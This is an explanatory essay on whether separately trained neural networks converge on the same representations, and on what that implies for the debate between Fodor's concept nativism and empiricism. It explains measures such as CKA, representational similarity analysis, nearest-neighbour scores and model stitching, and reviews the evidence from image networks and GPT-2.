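# Do independently trained neural networks converge on the same representations, and what does that show about where concepts come from?

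## What could fix which concepts a learner acquires?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks recognise photographs, translate between languages and write text. Their builders choose the inputs and how to score the outputs, but mostly do not choose how the network encodes the inputs along the way. Even so, networks trained separately by different teams on different material sometimes encode things in similar ways.

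Some researchers take this convergence as evidence in an older dispute about where concepts come from. Empiricists hold that a mind starts with few or no concepts and gets the rest from experience, using a few general-purpose mechanisms. Nativists hold that many concepts may be innate, along with many specialised mechanisms. These researchers argue that if networks that began with nothing in common end up with the same concepts, the concepts must come from whatever the networks learned from. Whether that follows depends on how networks learn and on exactly what empiricists and nativists disagree about.

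### How a network is trained

A network that labels photographs takes in a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers reaching it by its own weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With that rule, a layer turns an input x into h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. The numbers in h, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer outputs a score for each possible label.

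Before training starts, someone has to choose the architecture (how many layers and units there are, and how they connect), the data, and the objective, which is a formula for how bad the outputs are. For the photograph sorter, the objective might penalise a low score on the correct label. For a language model, it usually penalises giving a low probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next in a text. The starting weights come from a random number generator. They need to differ because two units in a layer with identical connections would receive identical corrections and stay identical. A number called the seed determines the generator's output, and therefore the other random choices in the run, such as the order of the examples.

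Training then repeats one step, gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the objective's value, L. It works out for every weight how much a small increase would raise or lower L, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights and constants together, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, and η is the step size. After many thousands of repetitions, the network does well on its examples and, if training has worked, on new ones too.

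In both of these cases, the objective depends only on the final output, and many settings of the weights give almost the same output. In practice, two runs with different seeds will therefore finish with different weights. The question here is whether their representations also differ, which doesn't follow from the difference in weights.

In machine learning, a representation is the list of activations that a network produces for an input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) define it as a function f: X → ℝⁿ, which assigns a vector (a list of n numbers) to every input in a domain X, such as all photographs. A feature is a property of inputs that a single unit or a direction in the space of activations responds to. A direction is a fixed weighted mixture of units. A feature can be an edge at a certain angle, fur, or the fact that a sentence is in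 French.

Philosophers use "representation" more strictly, for a state that is about something, called its content, and can be wrong about it, as when someone sees a fox at dusk and takes it for a dog. Machine-learning researchers call any list of activations a representation, whatever it does, so finding similar activations in two networks does not by itself show that those activations are about the same things.

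Concepts belong to the philosophical side of this divide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) introduces them as the building blocks of thoughts. The concept DOG (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) is part of the thought that dogs bark and of the thought that the neighbour's dog is old. The default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation. On some rival views it is an ability, or an abstract object like the meaning of a word. Jerry Fodor, whose argument comes next, held the default view.

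### Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher of mind who gave nativism its most extreme modern form. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct his argument, which starts from a standard type of psychology experiment. The experimenter shows a subject cards with coloured shapes, asks which of them are "flurg", a made-up word, and tells her after each answer whether she was right. She may start by guessing that flurg things are circles, discover that a red circle is not flurg, and eventually settle on green things. She has learned something, but not the concept GREEN, because she could not have considered the guess that flurg things are green without already being able to think about green.

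A primitive concept is one that does not consist of other concepts. With that term the argument goes:

1. Learning a concept is a rational process, unlike getting one from a blow to the head or from surgery: the learner treats experience as evidence. The only process of that kind on offer is to form hypotheses about what the concept applies to and test them.
2. To state the correct hypothesis, the learner has to use the concept, or else the parts that make it up.
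3. A primitive concept has no parts, so a learner could state the hypothesis only by already having the concept. Nobody can learn a primitive concept.
4. A concept that someone has without having learned it is innate. So primitive concepts are innate.
5. Nearly all the concepts that single words express are primitive. So nearly all of them are innate.

The conclusion at step 5 is radical concept nativism, the view that concepts like CARBURETOR are innate, as well as concepts like CAUSE. Laurence and Margolis argue that this commits Fodor to at least 60,000 innate concepts, because an ordinary adult knows about that many words. They consider the half-million or so words in the *Oxford English Dictionary* a better estimate, though still a low one.

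The early steps of Fodor's argument are much less eccentric than its conclusion. In the symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Cognitive Science Society, 2005), Fodor pointed out that non-behaviourist empiricists from Locke onwards had accepted these steps, and that Hume thought it obvious that primitive concepts are innate. The classical empiricists could accept the steps without accepting the conclusion because they took the primitives to be a small stock of sensory concepts like RED and expected to build all other concepts from those.

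The argument therefore depends heavily on step 5, which is an empirical claim. Fodor's case for it was that definitions keep failing, and his main example was the verb "paint". Suppose that to paint a thing is to cover it with paint. That definition wrongly implies that an exploding paint factory paints the bystanders, and adding conditions still gives wrong results. If the definition requires an agent, a man who kicks a bucket of paint over his shoes has painted his shoes. If it requires an intention to cover the surface, Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, when he actually painted a picture on it. If covering the surface has to be the main intention, he painted the tip of his brush each time he dipped it.

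Many psychologists had by then given up on definitions in favour of prototypes, which list the features that instances of a concept typically have. Fodor replied that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. A goldfish is a poor example of a pet or a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish, so nobody could work out the prototype of PET FISH from the prototypes of PET and FISH. This seems a strong argument against taking concepts to be prototypes. It is weaker support for the claim that ordinary concepts have no internal structure, since someone might still find another alternative to definitions.

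### How Fodor changed his mind

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes versions of the argument that other discussions tend to treat as one. In 1975 Fodor was mainly concerned with expressive power. He argued that no one can learn a language more expressive than the one they already think in, much as no program written in Python enlarges what Python can express. He drew the radical conclusion about ordinary words in 1981, and even then he told readers that he was not convinced of it.

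Fodor's 1981 version relied on triggering. He accepted that experience plays a part in acquiring a concept, but he proposed that it does so by setting off a built-in process that makes the concept available. The experience doesn't serve as evidence for anything. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, describe imprinting in similar terms.

In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) describes a serious problem with this view, which he calls the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. People nearly always get the concept DOORKNOB from experience with doorknobs, and hardly ever from experience with giraffes or whipped cream. If experience only triggers concepts, there is no reason why the trigger should resemble the concept. Hypothesis testing would explain the match easily, because doorknobs are good evidence about doorknobs, but his argument had ruled it out for primitive concepts.

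Fodor responded by changing the account of what a doorknob is. By then, he held that having a concept means being "locked" to a property, so that a lawful connection runs from the property in the world to a symbol in the mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains, a person's beliefs about dogs may help maintain that connection, but having the concept DOG requires no particular belief. Fodor then proposed that being a doorknob just is having the property that minds like ours lock to after experience with typical doorknobs. On this account, the match between experience and concept follows from what doorknobs are, so no theory of learning has to explain it.

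Fodor models concept acquisition on colour. To acquire RED, a person needs sense organs to which red things look a certain way, and sense organs are not ideas. Acquiring DOORKNOB likewise takes innate mechanisms, perhaps elaborate and specialised ones, but they need not have any content. A concept could therefore be primitive without being innate. The chapter ends with "Maybe there aren't any innate ideas after all". In *Mad Dog Nativism*, Cowie (1998) took the book as a retraction of radical concept nativism, which seems right as far as the concepts themselves go. But Fodor did not retract the claim that acquiring them takes a rich endowment, where endowment means whatever a learner has before any experience.

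Fodor, meanwhile, strengthened his attack on learning. At the 2005 symposium he dropped the premise that most concepts are primitive, saying he had never needed it. He argued that if BACHELOR is the concept of an unmarried man, then anyone who can frame the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men can already think about unmarried men, and so already has BACHELOR. He added that a concept nobody learned might still not be innate, since there are other ways to acquire things. He committed himself to both points in his 2008 book, *LOT 2*. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) quote his claim there that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused", and note that he also allows in the book that there may be no innate concepts.

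In 2008, Fodor replaced concept learning with a two-stage process, which Rule and Piantadosi describe. A person first learns a stereotype of doorknobs by ordinary statistical inference, but the stereotype is not yet a concept. The brain then produces the concept through a process that has no psychological description. Fodor suggested thinking of the brain as having attractors, states towards which nearby states get pulled, so that a stereotype close enough to an attractor yields the corresponding concept. He gave little detail, but on this account two people with somewhat different experiences could arrive at exactly the same concept because their brains have the same attractors.

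### Candidates for what fixes a representation

Rule and Piantadosi observe that the 1975 argument also applies to neural networks. An architecture defines a space of possible weight settings, and each setting amounts to a different hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs. Training moves the network within this space but never enlarges it.

This is true, and it separates two things that "fixing which concepts a learner acquires" might mean: fixing the range of concepts the learner could ever acquire, or fixing which of these it ends up with. Fodor's 1975 argument is about the range, while comparisons between trained networks are about the outcome. For a large network, the range is so vast that the architecture leaves most of the outcome open. Something has to determine which representation the network learns, and there are five obvious candidates.

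The concepts a learner acquires could be fixed by its endowment, its data, its training task or chance. A network's endowment consists of its architecture, learning rule and starting weights, while a child's is whatever genes and early development supply. The training task can matter even when the data stay the same. For example, learning to name breeds pushes huskies and malamutes apart in a network's activations, but learning to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones does not. Chance comes in through the random seed. The starting weights are hard to classify because they are random but also part of the endowment.

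The remaining candidate is the world behind the data. Huh and colleagues describe an image and its caption as two projections of one underlying reality, so a network trained on images and one trained on text have a common source even if they share no data. Projections also lose information. In their example, touch could convey the shapes of some objects but not their colours. A data set can also contain patterns that the world lacks. If every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass, cows and grass are more strongly associated in the collection than in the world.

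Ideally, an experiment would change one candidate and hold the others constant. With neural networks, this is easy for the seed and feasible for the architecture, the task and the data. Researchers can't change the world without building a simulated one. They also can't raise the same child twice to compare the effects of a single change.

The candidates also work together, so it is a little misleading to speak of a single cause of a representation. Data alone never determine a representation, because many different solutions fit any finite set of examples equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these solutions rather than another. Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture and part from gradient descent, and both are endowment. A more sensible question is which differences between learners lead them to different representations.

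### The argument from convergence

Convergence means that independently trained networks come to have similar representations. The argument that runs from there to the origin of concepts has three premises:

1. Independent learners reach the same representations.
2. They share no endowment that would explain the agreement.
3. They share a world, or data drawn from it.

Therefore the world or the data fixes the representations.

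This argument works by elimination, but its premises don't rule out the training task as an explanation. Agreement well beyond what unrelated networks would show is evidence against chance, but two networks trained to apply the same thousand labels might agree because of the labels. A defender could add a premise that the tasks differ, or could count the task as part of the data. The second option is fairly natural for a model that predicts the next word, since the text supplies the right answers.

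To test whether learners reach the same representations, researchers first have to define agreement, because two networks may produce lists of numbers that differ in length and in which no number in one corresponds to any number in the other. Experiments can then test whether networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same features, and whether networks trained on different kinds, such as text and images, also converge. Huh and colleagues defend the strongest version of the claim that learners converge, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of data are all moving towards one shared statistical model of reality.

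The premise about endowment needs checking, because two networks with different seeds start with different weights but typically share a learning rule and often most of an architecture. Judging the premise requires knowing what makes networks converge when they do, and whether these shared features are the kind of endowment nativists had in mind.

Nativists have used agreement between learners as evidence for their own side. Laurence and Margolis quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who was sympathetic to Fodor on this point. Chomsky argued that children pick up a word from very few presentations, sometimes only one, and in ambiguous circumstances, yet all arrive at the same detailed understanding of it, so the concepts must be available before the experience. His argument has nearly the same first premise as the argument from convergence but the opposite conclusion. Agreement alone therefore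 favours neither side, because the conclusion depends on what the learners have in common. Children share a genome and, on Chomsky's account, get thin and patchy evidence, while networks get enormous amounts of data and supposedly share very little else.

The "or" in the third premise covers two different possibilities. Networks that agree may have converged on the world, or on the human record of it. Most of their training data is text that people wrote and photographs that people took, chose and captioned, so networks could acquire human concepts from that record.

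Finally, the conclusion is about representations in the machine-learning sense, while the old dispute is about concepts. The conclusion carries over to concepts only if two networks with the same similarity structure (the same pattern of which inputs lie close together and which far apart) thereby have the same concepts, and only if the networks learned those concepts from the data rather than having the data trigger them. Evidence that experience matters would not have changed Fodor's mind about the second condition. In *Concepts* he says that nobody, not even a radical nativist, doubts that acquiring a concept typically takes the right kind of experience. The disagreement was over whether people abstract their concepts from that experience or whether the experience merely triggers them.

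## How can two networks built differently be said to represent things alike?

The argument from convergence starts from the claim that independent learners reach the same representations, but Fodor doubted that anyone could say what "the same" means here. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), he and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that there is no common measure of sameness for two networks with different numbers of units. One reply to them anticipated the methods researchers now use to measure convergence.

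### The challenge to Churchland

Fodor and Lepore were criticizing Paul Churchland, a philosopher who used neural networks as a model of the mind. A layer of a network defines a space with one axis for each unit, and every input is a point in it. Churchland proposed that closeness in this space captures similarity of meaning. On this view, DOG lies near WOLF and far from LIGHTBULB, and such relations give DOG its content. He was in effect treating representations in the machine-learning sense as representations in the philosopher's sense.

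Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that the proposal would explain why different people judge similarity in much the same way, and why people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

Fodor and Lepore objected that the proposal compares concepts only within one space. To compare one person's DOG with another's, we first have to establish that the two people have the same space, which requires dimensions that stand for the same properties. But whether two dimensions stand for the same property is a question about sameness of meaning, the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer. In the passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote, Fodor and Lepore call this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

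A three-unit layer in one network and a ten-unit layer in another have no shared axes, so it makes no sense to ask whether an input lands at the same place in both.

### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that a point in Churchland's space gets its content from its relations to other points, but they argued that two such spaces can still be compared. If only the relations matter, it is enough to check whether the points stand at the same relative distances from one another in both spaces, without matching the axes.

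Their method runs m inputs through both networks. For each network, it calculates the straight-line distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, giving a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The score is the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the distances in one network are a fixed multiple of those in the other, and close to 0 if they have no linear relation. Shifting, rotating or mirroring all the activations of one network doesn't change the distances between them, and scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. The networks can have different numbers of units, because the length of each list depends only on the number of inputs.

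To try this out, they trained small networks to name colours. The data were 627 spectrophotometer patterns, each recording how much light a colour sample gave off at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. Every network had to assign each pattern one of five labels: red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Laakso and Cottrell thought of different input encodings as the sensory systems of different species, and used four:

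- The "real" encoding gave the network 12 of the original readings as decimals between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each of those 12 readings as an eight-digit binary number, which made 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units, with the most active units nearest its value.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the readings and gave only the pattern's position in the data set, from 001 to 627, as three digits.

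In the sequential encoding, a pattern's position carried a good deal of information about its label, because the data set listed the patterns by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on.

Each network had three hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks per encoding from different random starting weights, using 523 patterns for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. They compared the networks' hidden activations. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings had correlations above 0.8 when the encodings were real, binary or gaussian. Correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

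The agreement across encodings is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because most of the input encodings were already similar. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to differ, but when they applied their measure to the inputs, the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others, and the networks trained on it also agreed least with the rest. For the binary encoding, the correlation rose from about 0.6 between inputs to above 0.8 between trained networks, which is some evidence that training brought the networks together. But all twenty networks were learning the same five labels, which could account for much of the agreement.

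A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the real encoding (now with all 61 readings) and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the others, networks of different sizes with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.934, for both encodings. Their hidden activations had average correlations of only 0.232 (real) and 0.333 (sequential) with the inputs, so the networks had not just copied the inputs' arrangement. The correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it.

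The experiments therefore support one half of the reply to Fodor and Lepore, that networks with different numbers of units can be compared. In this task, the number of units made little difference to the result. The evidence for the other half, that learners with different senses arrive at the same arrangement, is weak. Laakso and Cottrell also took their measure to be a criterion of similar content. Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that it compares neural states, not what those states are about.

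### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Neuroscientists use nearly the same procedure under the name representational similarity analysis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as characterising a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. The researcher shows two systems the same stimuli, makes a table for each system of how much its responses to each pair of stimuli differ, and correlates the two tables. Laakso and Cottrell's method is the version that uses straight-line distances and an ordinary correlation.

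Because only the tables of dissimilarities are compared, the systems can be of quite different kinds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects, and so 276 pairs, to compare brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and layers of an artificial network. It correlated the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their sizes, so any distortion that preserves their order does not change the score.

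Machine-learning researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Its usual form takes three steps:

1. Run n inputs through both networks and write the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Subtract each column's average from its entries.
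2. Within each network, calculate the dot product of every pair of rows, by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The dot product is high if two inputs move the same units away from their averages in the same direction. This gives the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which both have n rows and n columns.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add everything up, and divide by a term that makes the score 1 when the tables are identical:

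CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA stays the same when one network's activations are rotated, mirrored, or all multiplied by the same number, or when its units are listed in another order. It changes when the activations are stretched more in one direction than in another.

There is a case for ignoring stretching, since the next layer could undo any stretch with different weights and leave the network's output unchanged. Some earlier measures are based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the weighted mixtures of units that correlate best across two networks. Their scores stay the same under any reversible linear transformation, including a stretch. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures can't tell certain layers apart. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others', a linear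 transformation can move the points into any other such arrangement, so these measures must give every such layer the same score. Kornblith and colleagues add that gradient descent is sensitive to how large the activations are in each direction, so stretching affects what a network goes on to learn.

They also tested the measures on ten networks of one ten-layer design, trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA did so 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. With transformers, the design behind most language models, the measures did about equally well. The test assumes that layers at the same depth should match, so it will mainly persuade people who already expect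 networks with different starting weights to be alike. Still, a score of 99.3% would be very unlikely if the layers had no consistent relation across networks.

These are only the best-known measures. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams mentions a review that found well over 30 in use. He notes that many are closely related. For example, representational similarity analysis becomes formally equivalent to CKA once it includes a step that subtracts the mean.

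### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues first looked for convergence using CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among networks trained on the same kind of data. CKA takes account of every pair of inputs, including how far apart a network places an orange and Bill Gates. The researchers thought the exact similarity of such unrelated things might not matter, so they turned to a measure that ignores most pairs.

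Their mutual nearest-neighbour score works as follows. For each item, list the k items closest to it in network A and the k items closest to it in network B. Count how many items are on both lists, divide by k, and average over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

Here S_A(i) is network A's list for item i, and the vertical bars stand for the number of items in common. To compare a vision network with a language network, Huh and colleagues treat an image and its caption as one item.

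Take six items, with k = 2. Network A has one unit and network B has two, and their activations are as follows:

| Item | Activation in A | Activations in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | (0, 0) | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | (1, 0) | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| horse | 3 | (4, 0) | dog, cat | car, van | 0 of 2 |
| car | 10 | (6, 0) | van, truck | van, horse | 1 of 2 |
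| van | 11 | (6, 1) | car, truck | car, horse | 1 of 2 |
| truck | 13 | (9, 0) | van, car | car, van | 2 of 2 |

Network A separates animals from vehicles. Network B places the horse closer to the vehicles, perhaps because people ride it. For the six items, the shares of nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common are 1, 1, 0, ½, ½ and 1. The similarity score is the average of these shares, 4/6, or about 0.67.

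The truck's neighbours come in a different order in the two networks, but the score depends only on which items are on the list. How far away they are doesn't affect the score. If the truck were a thousand times further out in network B, the car and the van would still be its two nearest neighbours, and no other item's list would change. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, call measures like this one ordinal, because they depend on the order of distances, and measures like CKA cardinal, because they depend on how large the distances are. A high neighbour score therefore shows less than a high CKA score, because two networks could share all their neighbourhoods and still arrange them quite differently.

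### What unrelated networks would score

The same two networks score 0.67 on shared neighbours, 0.84 on Laakso and Cottrell's distance correlation and 0.91 on CKA. The higher CKA score doesn't mean that they agree best on what CKA measures, because the three measures do not all give unrelated networks a score of zero.

For the neighbour score, the chance level is easy to work out. Pick an item. There are n − 1 others, and k of them are on network B's list. If the two networks are unrelated, each of the others is equally likely to be on that list, with probability k/(n − 1). Network A's list has k items, so on average k × k/(n − 1) of them will also be on B's list. Dividing by k gives the expected share:

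chance score = k/(n − 1)

Averaging over all the items doesn't change this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves the formula for independent representations without tied distances. In the example, the formula gives 2/5, or 0.4. Huh and colleagues compared images and captions with k = 10 and n = 1,024, for which it gives 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

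A raw score of 0.1 would therefore be about ten times the chance level in their set-up. With the same k and only 101 items, 0.1 would be the chance level. If k were n − 1, every list would contain every other item, and any two networks would score 1. Gröger and colleagues call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", which seems right.

When no simple formula gives the baseline, they estimate it by shuffling. They keep one network's activations fixed, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, and recalculate the score. Repeating this many times shows what the measure gives when the pairing is meaningless. In the six-item example, the average over all possible shuffles is 0 for the distance correlation, 0.20 for CKA and 0.40 for shared neighbours. CKA's average is above zero because the numerator of its formula is never negative, so chance agreement in one shuffle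 cannot cancel out chance disagreement in another. CKA's baseline also depends on the number of units, and Gröger and colleagues show that width and depth can both inflate raw scores.

Scores from single shuffles vary around the average. Of the 720 ways to assign network B's six points to the six items, 144, or one in five, give a neighbour score of 0.67 or more, so the example is poor evidence that the two networks are related. To account for this variation, Gröger and colleagues set a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed. They count anything below it as zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match is still 1. With a thousand items, shuffled scores usually vary much less, so a score only a little above chance can be informative.

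How researchers prepare the activations also affects how much agreement they measure. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the average activation and scaling every vector to the same length consistently raised the agreement between networks. Two published scores are hard to compare unless the researchers prepared the activations in the same way.

A score above the baseline shows that two networks share something for the chosen inputs, but not what they share. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two systems that represent each object as a point with two coordinates. One system measures the similarity of two objects by the straight-line distance between their points, and the other by the angle between the lines that join the points to the origin. The two tables of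 similarities correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles, placed so that nearby points also lay at small angles. The correlation was low for a set of dogs and aeroplanes from the same imaginary population, although the systems had not changed. In data from monkey and human brains, the researchers again found that systems that represent objects differently can correlate strongly, and that the correlation can depend on which objects are chosen.

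This is a serious objection to inferring that two systems work in the same way. It is a weaker objection to the claim that two networks have the same similarity structure, as they did for the birds and bicycles. But it means that such a claim applies to a particular set of inputs, so researchers need to try other sets before they generalise.

### Swapping layers between networks

Model stitching compares two networks by joining them, rather than by tabulating similarities. The experimenter connects the early layers of network B to the late layers of network A through a new layer that performs a simple transformation, usually a linear one. Training adjusts only the new layer. If the combined network does A's task nearly as well as A does, then a simple transformation can convert the output of B's early layers into a form that A's late layers can use.

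*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the technique with AlexNet, a network for labelling photographs that gave the wrong top label 43% of the time. Plugging in another network's early layers without translation raised the error above 99%, so the networks were not compatible unit by unit. Adding a trained stitching layer after the first layer brought the error back to 43%, even when the borrowed layer came from a network trained on photographs of places instead of AlexNet's own data. Deeper layers were harder to exchange. With stitching after the fifth layer, the error was 50% when the borrowed layers came from a network trained on the same photographs as AlexNet and 65% when they came from the one trained on places.

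Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed this into a general measure. They define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min over s of L(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A)

where s is the stitching layer, L is the error on the task, and the small circles mean that each part feeds into the next. The obvious worry is that the stitching layer might do the work itself and turn any activations at all into something usable. To check, they stitched in the early layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, particularly when the join came late in the network. A successful stitch near the input is correspondingly weaker evidence, because random weights do less harm there.

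Two networks can differ in more ways and still have a low penalty than they can and still have a high CKA score. The stitching layer can stretch, squash or discard directions, so the two networks' distances need not match. For example, Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 units with random activations to a layer lowers CKA, but the stitching layer can discard them. The penalty can also depend on which network supplies the early layers. They found that early layers from a network trained on more photographs improved a network trained on fewer, whereas a symmetric measure could have shown only that the two differed. However, the result depends on the task. If A only has to tell animals from objects, the test cannot show whether B represents breeds of dog as A does.

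The measures can give very different results for the same pair of networks. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with labels to one that had learned its features from the same photographs without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty was never more than 3 percentage points. They consider stitching the better measure, partly because its results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. That reason is questionable, since the intuition is what needs testing. The two results are compatible because the layers could carry the same useful information and still place the photographs at different distances from one another. Williams also distinguishes whether one system contains the information needed to reconstruct another from whether both organise it in the same way, and he advises researchers to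 report several measures.

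## Do networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same features?

Distance correlations, CKA and neighbour scores compare whole layers and ignore rotations, so two layers can get a perfect score even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. To find out whether networks learn the same features, researchers have to compare single units or directions. Agreement should be easiest to find between networks that differ only in their random seed. If even those networks learn different features, chance must determine part of what a network learns.

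### Matching units in image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks similar in design to AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their starting weights, and each labelled between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test photographs correctly. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the unit with the most strongly correlated activations in the same layer of another network.

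Some pairs of units matched almost perfectly, but 17% of units in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. When the researchers used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, the best and worst matches in the first two layers were much the same.

If a unit in one network has no counterpart in another, the second network may still carry the same information. Suppose one network has four units that each respond to a separate feature, and that the features are independent and vary equally. Another network could carry the same information in four units that each add or subtract all four features in equal parts, each in a different combination. No unit in either network would then have a correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the other. Yet the two sets of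 units are different axes for the same subspace, which means that weighted sums of either set can produce exactly the same patterns of activation.

Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not tell whether the features were unique to each network or the fitting had gone wrong. They concluded that networks learn the same subspaces with different axes, but their evidence comes mainly from the first two layers.

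Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, applied a stricter test to subspaces. They started with all the units in a given layer of two networks and removed any unit whose activations they could not reconstruct, to within a fixed error, from a weighted sum of the other network's remaining units. They repeated this until no more units failed, then scored the match by the share of units left. For each of several designs, they trained five networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the output sometimes scored high, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the networks having to give the same correct answers.

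This result is hard to reconcile with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA nearly always identifies the corresponding layer in a network trained from a different seed. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really differ or subspace matching is a poor measure. Their strict procedure excludes any unit that misses the error limit, even narrowly. Each exclusion leaves fewer units from which to reconstruct the others, so one failure can lead to others. CKA, by contrast, depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Both results could be correct if the networks agree on those directions and differ in the many directions with less variation.

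### The universality claim and units in language models

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that the same features, and the same circuits connecting them, form in many different networks. They presented this universality claim as speculation, although researchers had already found units that detect curves in several image networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that the claim would have great practical value if true, because researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and use it to look up the parts of each new network.

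*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for units shared by image networks with different designs and purposes. It compares a network that generates images with several that analyse them, using 1,600 generated images. Two units match if each is among the other's five closest units, and a unit in the generating network qualifies only if it has a match in all the others. Some of the matched units respond to edges and others to faces. This shows that some features recur even when the task changes, but because the search was designed to find shared units, the examples don't show how typical such units are.

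Gurnee and colleagues counted the units that recur across language models. They used five versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They chose this setup to maximize the chance of finding shared units. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and calculated the correlation between every unit in one model and every unit in the other four.

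With so many units to choose from, some would correlate fairly well by chance. To allow for this, the researchers also multiplied each layer of the other models by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation. This keeps the layer's information but replaces its units with arbitrary mixtures of them. The excess correlation of unit i is

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

where M is the set of other models, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and unit j of model m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the same correlation after the rotation. Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while noting that no threshold is principled. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed, or a little over 1%. In the small GPT-2, 4.16% did.

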